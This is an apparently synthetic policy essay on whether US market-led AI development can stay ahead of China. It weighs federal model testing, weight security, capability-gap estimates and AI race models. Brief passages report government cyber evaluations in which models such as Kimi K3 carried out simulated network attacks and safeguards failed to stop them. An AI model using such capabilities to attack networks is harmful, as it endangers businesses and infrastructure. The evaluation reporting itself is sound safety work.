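# Can market-led AI policy keep the United States ahead of China? The case for and against federal testing and protection of frontier models

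## What is the argument about?

American companies lead the world on most measures of what AI systems can do. They raise money from private investors, decide for themselves what to build and release it when they judge it ready. Buchanan and Collins (2025) point out in *The AI Grand Bargain* that earlier strategic technologies, including nuclear weapons, space travel and the internet, grew out of government projects or large public funding. China's government treats AI as a national project and gives its technology firms policy support and help with security. The American dispute is about whether companies working mostly on their own can stay ahead of that effort, and what Washington should do in either case.

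### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a letter. AI models improve quickly, so a rule about frontier models covers different systems from one year to the next.

To train a model, a developer runs text and other data through an enormous set of adjustable numbers, which a computer corrects repeatedly until the output improves. The final numbers are the model's *weights*. They are stored in a file, and whoever copies it can run the model without paying to train it. Buchanan and Collins expect Chinese spies to target weights in particular because a company that received them would save development time and the cost of training. The company would still need *compute*, the processing power that developers use to train and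 run models, which comes chiefly from specialised chips.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, run and modify. A hospital or bank that cannot send its records to an outside firm can run one of these *open-weight models* on its own machines. But a developer cannot withdraw the weights once others have copied them, and a security agency cannot keep published weights secret. Proposals to guard weights therefore concern closed models, which the developer keeps on its own servers and sells access to.

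*Pre-deployment evaluation* means testing a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before its release. The developer gives outside testers access to the model. They give it tasks that would interest an attacker, such as finding security holes in widely used software, try to bypass the safeguards that should make it refuse, and report what they find. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this work. CAISI is a small body in the Commerce Department that was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It has worked with the Department of Energy and the AI company Anthropic, for example, to find out whether frontier models contain dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons. Companies take part voluntarily. *Licensing*, by contrast, would forbid a developer to release a model until the government approves it.

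### Three claims

Three claims run through the debate, and people often argue for them, or against them, as if they were one:

- (a) The market alone will not keep the American lead over China.
- (b) The government should test frontier models for national-security risks.
- (c) The government should help protect those models from foreign intelligence services.

Part of the confusion comes from an older split in American AI policy. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a debate that for years had two camps. "Doomers" wanted models tested before release, and "accelerationists" wanted speed and global dominance. Both assumed that more testing meant less speed and dominance, so a person's opinion on testing was then a fair guide to their opinion on the race.

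The claims need different evidence, though. The claim that the market alone will keep the United States ahead is a forecast, and it depends on such things as chips, electricity, scientists and what China does next. The case for testing would stand even if China had no AI industry, because a model that can break into a hospital's computers is a hazard whichever country is ahead. The case for protection rests on the facts that American companies hold something worth stealing and that the government can learn or do things about foreign spies that a company cannot. Buchanan and Collins suggest that the government share intelligence about hacking attempts, help vet foreign recruits, and advise on security procedures. A believer in free markets can accept all of that, because even a very small state has long had the job of catching thieves.

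The Trump administration's own programme accepts testing and protection but rejects the claim about the market. *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, describes a race for global dominance and aims to speed up innovation, build the data centres and power supply that AI requires, and lead in international diplomacy and security. Companies are to do the innovating, and the government is to support them largely by repealing regulations that hinder AI and steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. The administration writes that "AI is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage."

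Yet the same plan, archived in full by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), directs federal testers at CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for national-security risks in partnership with their developers. The plan's rationale is that because America leads the race, the dangers in American models show what its adversaries will soon possess. The introduction adds that the country must prevent malicious actors from misusing or stealing its advanced technologies.

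President Trump combined the same three views in June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He credits the American lead to the industry's talent and to his refusal to burden it with regulation. He then declares it federal policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, and asks agencies to design a voluntary scheme for examining models before release. (On theft the order is thinner than it sounds. None of its later sections gives an agency the job of defending a company's weights.)

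The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, took a similarly mixed position in May 2026. It warns that a regulatory choke point, however well meant, will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. But it accepts that developers could show CAISI a model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release to give the government time to identify threats, and it notes that this would require no new law.

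Hardly anyone argues for relying on "the market alone" in the literal sense. Even the Action Plan calls for export controls (legal restrictions on supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals) and for federal support for research and for training the electricians who wire data centres. Buchanan and Collins, on the other side, ask mostly for electric power, visas and security help, and much less for rules about models. The disagreement over (a) is about whether companies with ordinary government support and no special rules will stay ahead, or whether the contest now calls for a much closer partnership between the industry and the state.

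The value of testing can also be a reason to doubt that the market alone will keep the United States ahead. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that businesses and the armed forces will hold back from using the most powerful models until they can trust them, so the country that best understands its models can put them to use fastest. They think market competition won't produce that understanding by itself, because companies direct their computing power toward whatever earns the most. If they are right, testing and the research behind it help to keep the lead. But this argument rests on its own premises about trust and adoption, and the case for testing dangerous models does not depend on it.

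### Who holds which view

The administration argues for speed. The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* reported that Trump, asked on 10 September 2026 whether he worried that AI might lead to human extinction, said he worried instead about what would happen "if we don't win AI". His officials are divided. According to the newspaper's anonymous sources, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross want stronger protections, while science adviser Michael Kratsios and former AI czar David Sacks share the industry's view that regulation risks stifling innovation. Sacks has argued that almost any guardrail would entrench a few large companies and give China a chance to overtake the United States.

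Free-market institutes argue for speed on principle. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, told a House subcommittee that American developers risk being squeezed between European regulation and a mass of state and local mandates, which would undercut efforts to stay ahead of China. His general position is called "permissionless innovation". R Street's *The high price of regulating AI* summarizes it as letting experiments go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws to deal with specific abuses. Winter and Bullock write in *Radical Optionality* that this leaves government to enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. That comes close to *laissez-faire* AI policy, which leaves the development and release of AI to companies and makes no federal rules specifically for it. However, Thierer does want Congress to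 solve the problem he sees in the state laws.

A *light-touch* policy allows a few narrow federal rules. Its best-known advocate is Dean Ball, who makes the case in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. Ball helped draft the Action Plan in the White House and now works at the Foundation for American Innovation. He rejects nationalisation because he expects it would drive away talent and capital. He also rejects a licensing body, because he thinks no single agency could handle such varied risks or should hold so much power. He wants developers to be open about the gravest risks, CAISI to have money to test models, and private organisations to check whether companies' safety claims are true. He gives up on laissez-faire because of what the newest models can do, and his argument does not depend on predicting that China will otherwise win.

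Buchanan and Collins do make something like that prediction. Both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, and Buchanan, as the essay discloses, advises AI companies including Anthropic. They argue that the American way of developing AI is reaching its limits, and they propose a bargain between the government and the industry. The government would supply energy, stay open to foreign talent and defend against espionage, while the industry would help the government understand AI and use it for national security. Their model is the nineteenth-century American railways, which private companies mostly planned and built while the government arranged permits and set safety rules.

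Others object to the idea of a race. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* argues that neither America nor China can achieve true technological dominance, and criticises the administration for treating AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* calls the race a zero-sum frame, poorly suited to a technology that demands collaboration across cultures. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* accepts that the two countries are competing, but argues that they are in at least five races. It contends that the United States' narrow lead in building the most advanced AI hides a weaker position in the other four, which include bringing AI into the economy and into national-security organisations. Even analysts who accept the goal of leadership question the vocabulary. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American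 Security (CNAS), commenting on the Action Plan in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), noted that a government that publicly calls for "dominance" may struggle to persuade its allies to depend on its technology.

Both sides of the argument spent money on the 2026 congressional elections. Public First, a political group partly funded by Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter regulation, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future, backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and others in the technology industry, spent at least $54 million in favour of light-touch federal rules. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Leading the Future's record is less impressive than it looks, because it backed plenty of candidates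 in safe seats, many of whom had little history on AI.

### The policy so far

In October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and three days later signed his own order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The Action Plan followed on 23 July 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it declined to release generally because it was so good at hacking, and Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jay Powell, called the heads of the large banks to an urgent meeting about it. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the order that invites companies to give the government early access to such models. A law firm observed on Mondaq that this was a notable departure for an administration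 that had consistently resisted anything likely to impede innovation. On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress. AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* reports that voters were concerned about high prices, the war with Iran and government corruption. The result was therefore hardly a referendum on AI, although two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. The new Congress sits from January 2027, and Trump has already threatened to veto its bills.

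## Who is ahead, and what would winning mean?

In January 2025 a Chinese company called DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, and claimed to have trained it for $6 million. Nvidia, the American company whose chips AI developers want most, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day. American companies were still ahead on broad measures of what models can do, although 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* recounts that everyone was suddenly saying China had caught up. American companies remain ahead on those measures by about half a year, and are much further ahead in computing power and revenue. It is harder to establish whether they are ahead in putting AI to use, and some people doubt that "ahead" is the right word at all.

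### Counting the months

The *capability gap* is the number of months between an American model first reaching a level of performance and a Chinese model matching it. Researchers measure performance with *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test tasks. They combine many benchmarks into an index because a model can be good at physics questions and bad at repairing software.

A widely used index of AI progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025, scored 145.05. The first American model to score that high was o3, which OpenAI released 204 days earlier, on 16 April, and which scored 146.76. That gap of a little under seven months is close to the average since 2023, which Epoch AI puts at seven months, with a range of four to 14.

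These figures are rougher than they look. The likely range for K2 Thinking's score runs from 142.80 to 146.99. By Epoch AI's reckoning the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the uncertainty about this one model is worth three or four months of progress. It also matters which Chinese model one picks. Alibaba's Qwen3 had scored 145.26 in July, a fifth of a point more than Kimi, and only 100 days after o3. (That is shorter than the published minimum of four months, probably because Epoch AI starts from each American record and waits for a Chinese model to beat it.)

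The gap in months can also be small when the gap in ability is large. If an American company released a much better model tomorrow, the best Chinese model would immediately fall further behind in points, but the gap in months would grow by only a day, because the older American model it matches would be only a day older.

The date of the measurement matters for the same reason. The engineer Sebastian Raschka compares open-weight models with closed ones on a fixed version of an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. According to a Japanese summary of his work, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 when Kimi was released, 64 days after Fable 5.1. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) mistakenly gives the catch-up time as 93 days. That was Fable 5.1's age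 on 3 December 2026, a month after Kimi had matched it.

Percentages are an even worse measure of the gap, because a few percent can equal months of progress. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap in October at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek's best model was about 5 percent below OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the Epoch index. At 14 points a year, that difference takes roughly six months to gain.

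### The current estimates

CAISI (2026) published its own figure in May, after testing DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, from mathematics to hacking. It used a method from the study of school exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it rises with ability. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, which places every model on one scale. V4 Pro scored 800 on that scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than twelve times as high. V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

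The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing frontier models, looked only at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models with closed ones on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026. On the short tasks, it performed like Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had found gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so on this measure the Chinese developers have gained ground.

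Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, gained some more ground. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well short of the leaders. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. The leading models used about 20 of them to gain the ability to run any code on the target, the worst outcome for a victim, while K3 did so with none.

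Epoch estimated that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, as Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reviewed the evidence in December and settled on the same range.

| Who estimated it | Date | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
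| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models, general index | 7 months on average since 2023 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general index | 4 months on average since January |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
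| Epoch, in Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, in HeadTopics | December 2026 | Open-weight and closed models at release, fixed index | 2 to 6 months |
| ChinaTalk | December 2026 | Review of published estimates | 6 to 7 months, plus about 2 for unreleased models |

Three of these rows compare open-weight models with closed ones, though people often quote them as comparisons between China and the United States. The two comparisons mostly overlap because the best open-weight models are Chinese. But American companies also publish weights (Raschka's list includes an Amazon model that was 175 days behind), and a Chinese company can keep its best model closed.

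### How the estimates could be wrong

A developer can make the gap look smaller than it is by tuning a model to do well on public benchmarks, or by reporting only the benchmarks on which it did well. CAISI found good evidence of this effect. On the tests in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 Pro looked as capable as American models two months old. It scored 90% on a well-known set of science questions, against 91% for Opus 4.6. On a private CAISI test, which asks the model to rewrite programs in another language, it scored 44% against 60%. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it can't have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

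Kimi K3 is a similar case. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot, but beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12. SPAR (2026), a research project, compared 194 self-reported scores with independent ones and found that developers' own scores were 5 percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. It also found that the gap between the two countries varied almost fivefold depending on the metric.

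Counting unreleased models would lengthen the American lead. Every estimate in the table starts from public release dates, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models inside the company for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead to account for this, but that figure is one writer's personal estimate, and nobody outside the companies can check it.

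Hacking tests also have problems. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. Moonshot deliberately left cyberattack material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Inc. Russia. A poor result for that model in a hacking test would reveal little about what Moonshot can build.

Chinese developers also gain some ability from American models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Benchmark scores don't separate this ability from the rest. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore want to separate China's "homegrown" capabilities from those it derives from the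 United States. A bank that worries about Chinese hackers should use the measured gap, because hackers can use a distilled model as well as any other. Someone who wants to know whether China could take the lead should pay more attention to the 13- or 14-month estimate, since a company can't copy a model that nobody has built yet.

### Chips, money and customers

The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Each step up in ability requires a multiple of the compute that the last one did, so even a large advantage in compute produces a modest lead in time. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by ChinaTalk, calculates that a sixteenfold advantage should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. That is a little over three months for each of the four doublings.

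In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4 used roughly 120 times as much training compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored 2.4 points higher, though the compute figure for Grok is speculative. The measured gap between American and Chinese models is only about half of the 13 months expected from the difference in chips, and the Institute for Progress attributes most of that shortfall to distillation. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) calls it "a bit off-putting" that the Americans can't pull away with such resources.

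The advantage in chips may be starting to matter more. After the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese customers, Zhipu reportedly postponed some releases. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could grow to nine months, though that forecast is based on a few weeks of news. Standings on the indexes also change quickly. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the main Artificial Analysis index in October. By late November, it had 47 points and was behind OpenAI, Google and Meta, as well as the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, which had 65. Better American models explain part of that change, but Artificial Analysis had also revised its method.

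American AI companies are far ahead of Chinese ones in revenue, which matters because it pays for chips and researchers. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, and ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week.

But revenue is a bad guide to how many people use Chinese models, since a business that downloads open weights and runs them on its own machines may pay the developer nothing. Moonshot charges $2 for a million tokens (fragments of words) of input to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a fifth of the $10 Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.1. The chief executive of Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, told the press that the company halved its spending on AI by switching to Kimi and GLM. Inc. Russia reports that the delivery company DoorDash gives Kimi some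 of its simpler tasks. The price gap can be much larger for hacking. One long simulated attack cost UK AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

The US government takes these other measures seriously. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says CAISI must assess the adoption of foreign AI systems and the state of international competition, as well as the models' capabilities.

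The evidence is much thinner for industry and the armed forces. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* may well be right that the United States is weaker in these areas than in building models, but neither government publishes anything comparable to a benchmark score for its army's use of AI. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI who studies Chinese AI, warns that claims about China's strengths often mistake a plan for an achievement. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that they may also mistake a resource for a capability. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry consumes almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't make up for missing chips.

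### Is there anything to win?

The United States leads clearly in models, compute and revenue, while China competes strongly on price and open weights. Whether the United States is winning depends on which of these matters most. It has had the best model continuously since 2023. But if winning means having the world's businesses build on a country's technology, either country could still win, because a cheap model six months behind the best may be good enough for those businesses.

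Even people who compare only the best models mean different things by a lead. David Sacks has argued that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counts, and he wants to protect that lead by going faster. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants American companies to use their lead to slow down and make their models safer, and he accepts that they can slow down by no more than the lead they hold. Qian went to Washington and asked people who want a larger lead how large it would have to be. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied only that larger was better, which means no lead would ever be enough.

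*The Myth of the AI Race* rejects the idea of a single finish line, and results since 2023 give it some support. American companies have set every record on the Epoch index in that time, but Chinese companies have repeatedly matched their scores some months later. An American company that stopped improving its models would expect Chinese models to catch up within the year.

One way the race might have a finish line is if AI began to speed up its own development. AI research is mostly software work, and ChinaTalk notes that a model able to program by itself could help build its successor. If each generation then sped up the next, a country six months ahead at the start might end up years ahead. Some of the urgency in Washington makes sense only on this assumption. The estimates so far show little sign of this effect, since the gap of six or seven months in late 2026 is about the same as the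 average since 2023. But they mostly cover public models, and a company would presumably notice the effect first in models it had not released.

A lead can be worth having even if it is temporary. Hacking is the clearest case, because the same model can find security holes for defenders who want to fix them and attackers who want to exploit them. In April 2026 two closed American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. As long as only closed models have such abilities, their developers can choose who gets access, watch for misuse and ban offenders. They lose that control once anyone can download a model with the same abilities. UK AISI therefore describes the gap between closed and downloadable models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best models can find and fix their weaknesses first.

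Kimi K3 illustrates how short that time is. In one of ten attempts, it completed the whole 32-step attack on the simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Only a few closed models had done this before. UK AISI and CAISI caution that the network had no active defenders and that the test had no penalty for setting off alarms. They conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended businesses on its own once someone directs it to and gives it access to the network. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights within days.

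Qian asks how large a lead is enough. For this purpose, at least, it has to be longer than hospitals, banks and software companies take to fix the flaws the newest models can find. On UK AISI's figures, they have four to seven months, and they would have less if an American company published comparable weights first.

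## Why might the market alone fail to keep the lead?

Private money paid for most of what American AI companies have achieved, and Buchanan and Collins begin by explaining why that worked. Governments had to pay for nuclear weapons and space flight because neither had customers at first, whereas AI had paying customers almost at once. AI also grew out of cloud computing, a business that private companies had mastered and the government had not. Investors saw revenue rising and put up sums that once only governments could have raised.

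Buchanan and Collins argue that money alone can no longer buy what American AI companies need. A company with unlimited capital may still wait years for a grid connection or lose a scientist whose visa expires, and it has to defend itself against spies backed by a foreign state. They think companies now need the government's help with all three problems. China has plenty of electricity, and its government already helps its technology firms with security. Buchanan and Collins therefore expect the American lead to erode, and perhaps to end, unless Washington does more.

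That argument is about bottlenecks, but the part about spies also rests on an older economic argument that the essay mostly leaves unstated. Even a rich and well-run company will spend too little on security if other people bear most of the damage when that security fails. The two arguments could be wrong for different reasons, so it helps to consider them separately.

### Electricity and visas

Anthropic estimated in 2025 that the United States would need 50 gigawatts of new power for AI alone by 2028. Buchanan and Collins add that data centres could consume up to 12 percent of American electricity by then. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has called power the "single biggest constraint" on progress. Between 2005 and 2020, the country added almost no net new power.

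The 50 gigawatts are a forecast for 2028 by a company that wants the power (and that Buchanan advises), and it is too early in 2026 to know whether the forecast was right. According to the essay, the United States added more than 100 gigawatts of capacity after Biden took office in 2021. If that took about four years, the pace was about 25 gigawatts a year, while 50 gigawatts in three years is about 17 a year. American builders can evidently add that much capacity. The task is hard because AI needs the power on top of everyone else's, at all hours, and in places where a data centre can connect to the grid.

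Buchanan and Collins also point out that China has installed over 90 gigawatts of clean capacity in some months, almost double what American AI companies are expected to need. This comparison overstates China's advantage, because solar panels and wind turbines produce much less on average than their rated capacity. Chinese developers are also still short of chips. In late 2026 the American lead was close to its average since 2023, so any shortage of power had not yet reduced it.

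A power shortage could also reduce the United States' control over American models. Companies that can't get power at home will feel pressure to build data centres in the Gulf states, where a displeased government could switch them off. Measuring the lead in months would not reveal this loss of control, because the models would still be American and still top the benchmarks.

Buchanan and Collins write that 70 percent of top AI researchers based in the United States were born abroad. This figure, the best-known one about talent, comes from a Georgetown University study of AI research from 2010 to 2021, so it predates ChatGPT and the hiring boom that followed. It is evidence of how the United States got its lead, but only a rough guide to who works at the frontier companies in 2026. Sullivan (2026), who was Biden's national security adviser, writes more loosely in *The Tech High Ground* that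 a high concentration of engineers in areas such as AI come from other countries.

Other figures in the essay support the same conclusion. Before Trump's second term, 70 percent of graduate students in AI at American universities came from abroad, and most such students have historically stayed in the country. In September 2025 the administration announced a $100,000 fee on applications for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers. NAFSA, an association of international educators, made a preliminary projection that foreign enrolment would fall by 30 to 40 percent that year. Even if that projection was right, students who stayed away in 2025 would have needed several years to become leading researchers, so the steady capability gap in 2026 is weak evidence against this part of the argument.

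Both shortages may be the result of government policy rather than market failure. Buchanan and Collins themselves blame slow construction on a "thicket of government and utility regulations" and procedural delays. Environmental assessments take years, and a transmission line that crosses several states has to meet each state's requirements. They also say that American policy keeps foreign scientists out. A free-market economist could accept all these facts and conclude that the government should remove these barriers and leave the rest to the market.

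I think that conclusion is half right.

Only the government can repeal a permit rule or issue a visa, so it has to act either way. But these two bottlenecks mostly require it to do better what it already does. The Trump administration agrees about electricity, and Buchanan and Collins complain mainly that it has delivered too little. On immigration, they and the administration disagree about which direction policy should take.

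Sullivan would go further and use public investment, guaranteed minimum prices and government purchasing to support strategic industries that private investors neglect. Batteries and drones may be such industries, but frontier AI is not, because it attracts more private capital than almost any other industry.

### Who pays for a stolen model?

An *externality* is a harm or benefit to someone other than the person who makes a decision. The theft of a frontier model could create a large externality. The developer might lose some customers, but the whole country would face a rival that had avoided the cost of training the model, or hackers with a new tool.

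Suppose a security measure costs a company $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 30% to 10%. If a theft would cost the company $500 million, the measure saves it an average of $100 million a year (20% of $500 million), so the company reasonably declines to buy it. But if the same theft would cost the country as a whole $5 billion, the measure would save the country an average of $1 billion a year, five times its price, and the company would still have no financial reason to buy it.

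A company buys protection when the reduction in the risk of theft, multiplied by its own loss from a theft, exceeds the cost of the protection. Here the company would buy it if a theft cost the company more than $1 billion. A government could bring the company to the break-even point by paying half the bill, or by making it liable for another $500 million of the damage. So even if the externality is real, that alone doesn't justify having officials run the company's security.

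Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, gives reasons in *Why Security Comes First* to think that a company loses much less from a theft than the country does. A company with lax security may never discover a theft, and if it does, the public may never hear of it, in which case customers can't punish the company. Brundage adds that security takes more than money. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he gives the example of letting fewer employees handle the model weights, which slows research and delays products. A company that does this alone gives its competitors an advantage, so he wants the companies to tighten security together.

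The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how companies in general have less incentive to prevent AI harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The harm from a quiet theft by an intelligence service has all three features.

But companies also have strong reasons to guard their models, because a closed model is the product they sell. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that controlling access to a model gives its developer subscriptions, dependent users, data about how people use the model, and power over the businesses that build on it. These gains can even lead a developer to restrict a model more than is good for society. In the invented example, a company that stood to lose $1.5 billion would save $300 million a year with the measure and would buy it without any help. A loss of that size is plausible, since American businesses already switch to Chinese models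 to save money, and a stolen copy of the best American model at Chinese prices would tempt many more.

A developer's incentive to prevent the theft of its model depends on what the thief would do with it. The developer loses customers if a competitor sells the model, which gives it a strong reason to prevent the theft, but it may lose nothing if a spy agency keeps the model for hacking. Companies left to themselves would therefore probably guard fairly well against competitors and less well against foreign governments.

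The national loss from stolen weights is just as uncertain. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that stolen weights become less valuable if most of the expense shifts from training a model to running it, since the thief still has to pay to run it. China's chip shortage strengthens this argument if the thief wants to serve millions of customers. The argument is much weaker for hacking, because UK AISI's simulated attacks cost so little that an intelligence service could afford a great many.

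Competition doesn't always make companies careless. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies a language model to competing businesses, which build products on it. Competition generally leads those businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The developer may still spend too little, because it can't collect the full value of its safety work from them. The paper covers harms such as misuse and misinformation rather than theft, but a developer deciding how much to spend on preventing theft faces much the same problem.

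### What a company cannot know

The example assumes that the company knows the odds, which it may not. A company can study its own networks, but an intelligence agency may know that a foreign service has chosen the company as a target and what methods it plans to use. That information is classified, so no security firm can sell it.

A company may decline to buy protection because it underestimates the risk of theft, even when its own loss would be large. Suppose the company that stood to lose $1.5 billion believes the yearly chance of theft is 5% when it is really 30%. The measure cuts the risk by two-thirds, so the company expects a reduction of just over three percentage points, worth about $50 million. It declines to spend $200 million, although the true expected saving is $300 million. A briefing on the actual risk would correct this mistake without any subsidy or rule.

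This seems to me the firmest part of the case for federal help,

 because the government has something that the market can't supply. Buchanan and Collins compare it with the assistance that defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure already receive. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, suggest sharing intelligence with developers and giving them more access to government vetting of staff and simulated break-ins. Companies could accept all of this voluntarily. The drawback, as Mitch and colleagues acknowledge, is that security would remain uneven, since some companies would accept the help and others would not.

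A sceptic can also doubt that the help would achieve much. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it implausible to make information security strong enough to stop a superpower, and recommends defending against terrorists and rogue insiders instead. If that is right, the help may reduce the chance of theft only slightly. In the invented example, a measure that cuts that chance from 30% to 25% saves the country $250 million a year, barely more than it costs.

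### Why racers cut corners

Competition can also make companies less careful than any of them would like to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the classic model of this. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

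A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses the same safety level, s. A team that cuts its safety slightly below s raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises with μ, because a larger μ makes skill matter more relative to the advantage from cutting corners.

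Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

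The surprising result is that teams are safest when they don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak will take risks, and so will a leader that sees a rival close behind.

In this model the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption for a race between two states. It adds a number, m, for how decisive a lead is. A state that is half a point ahead in performance wins 62% of the time when m is 1, and more than 99% of the time when m is 10. Risk usually rises with m, because states are more tempted to skimp on safety when a small advantage decides the race.

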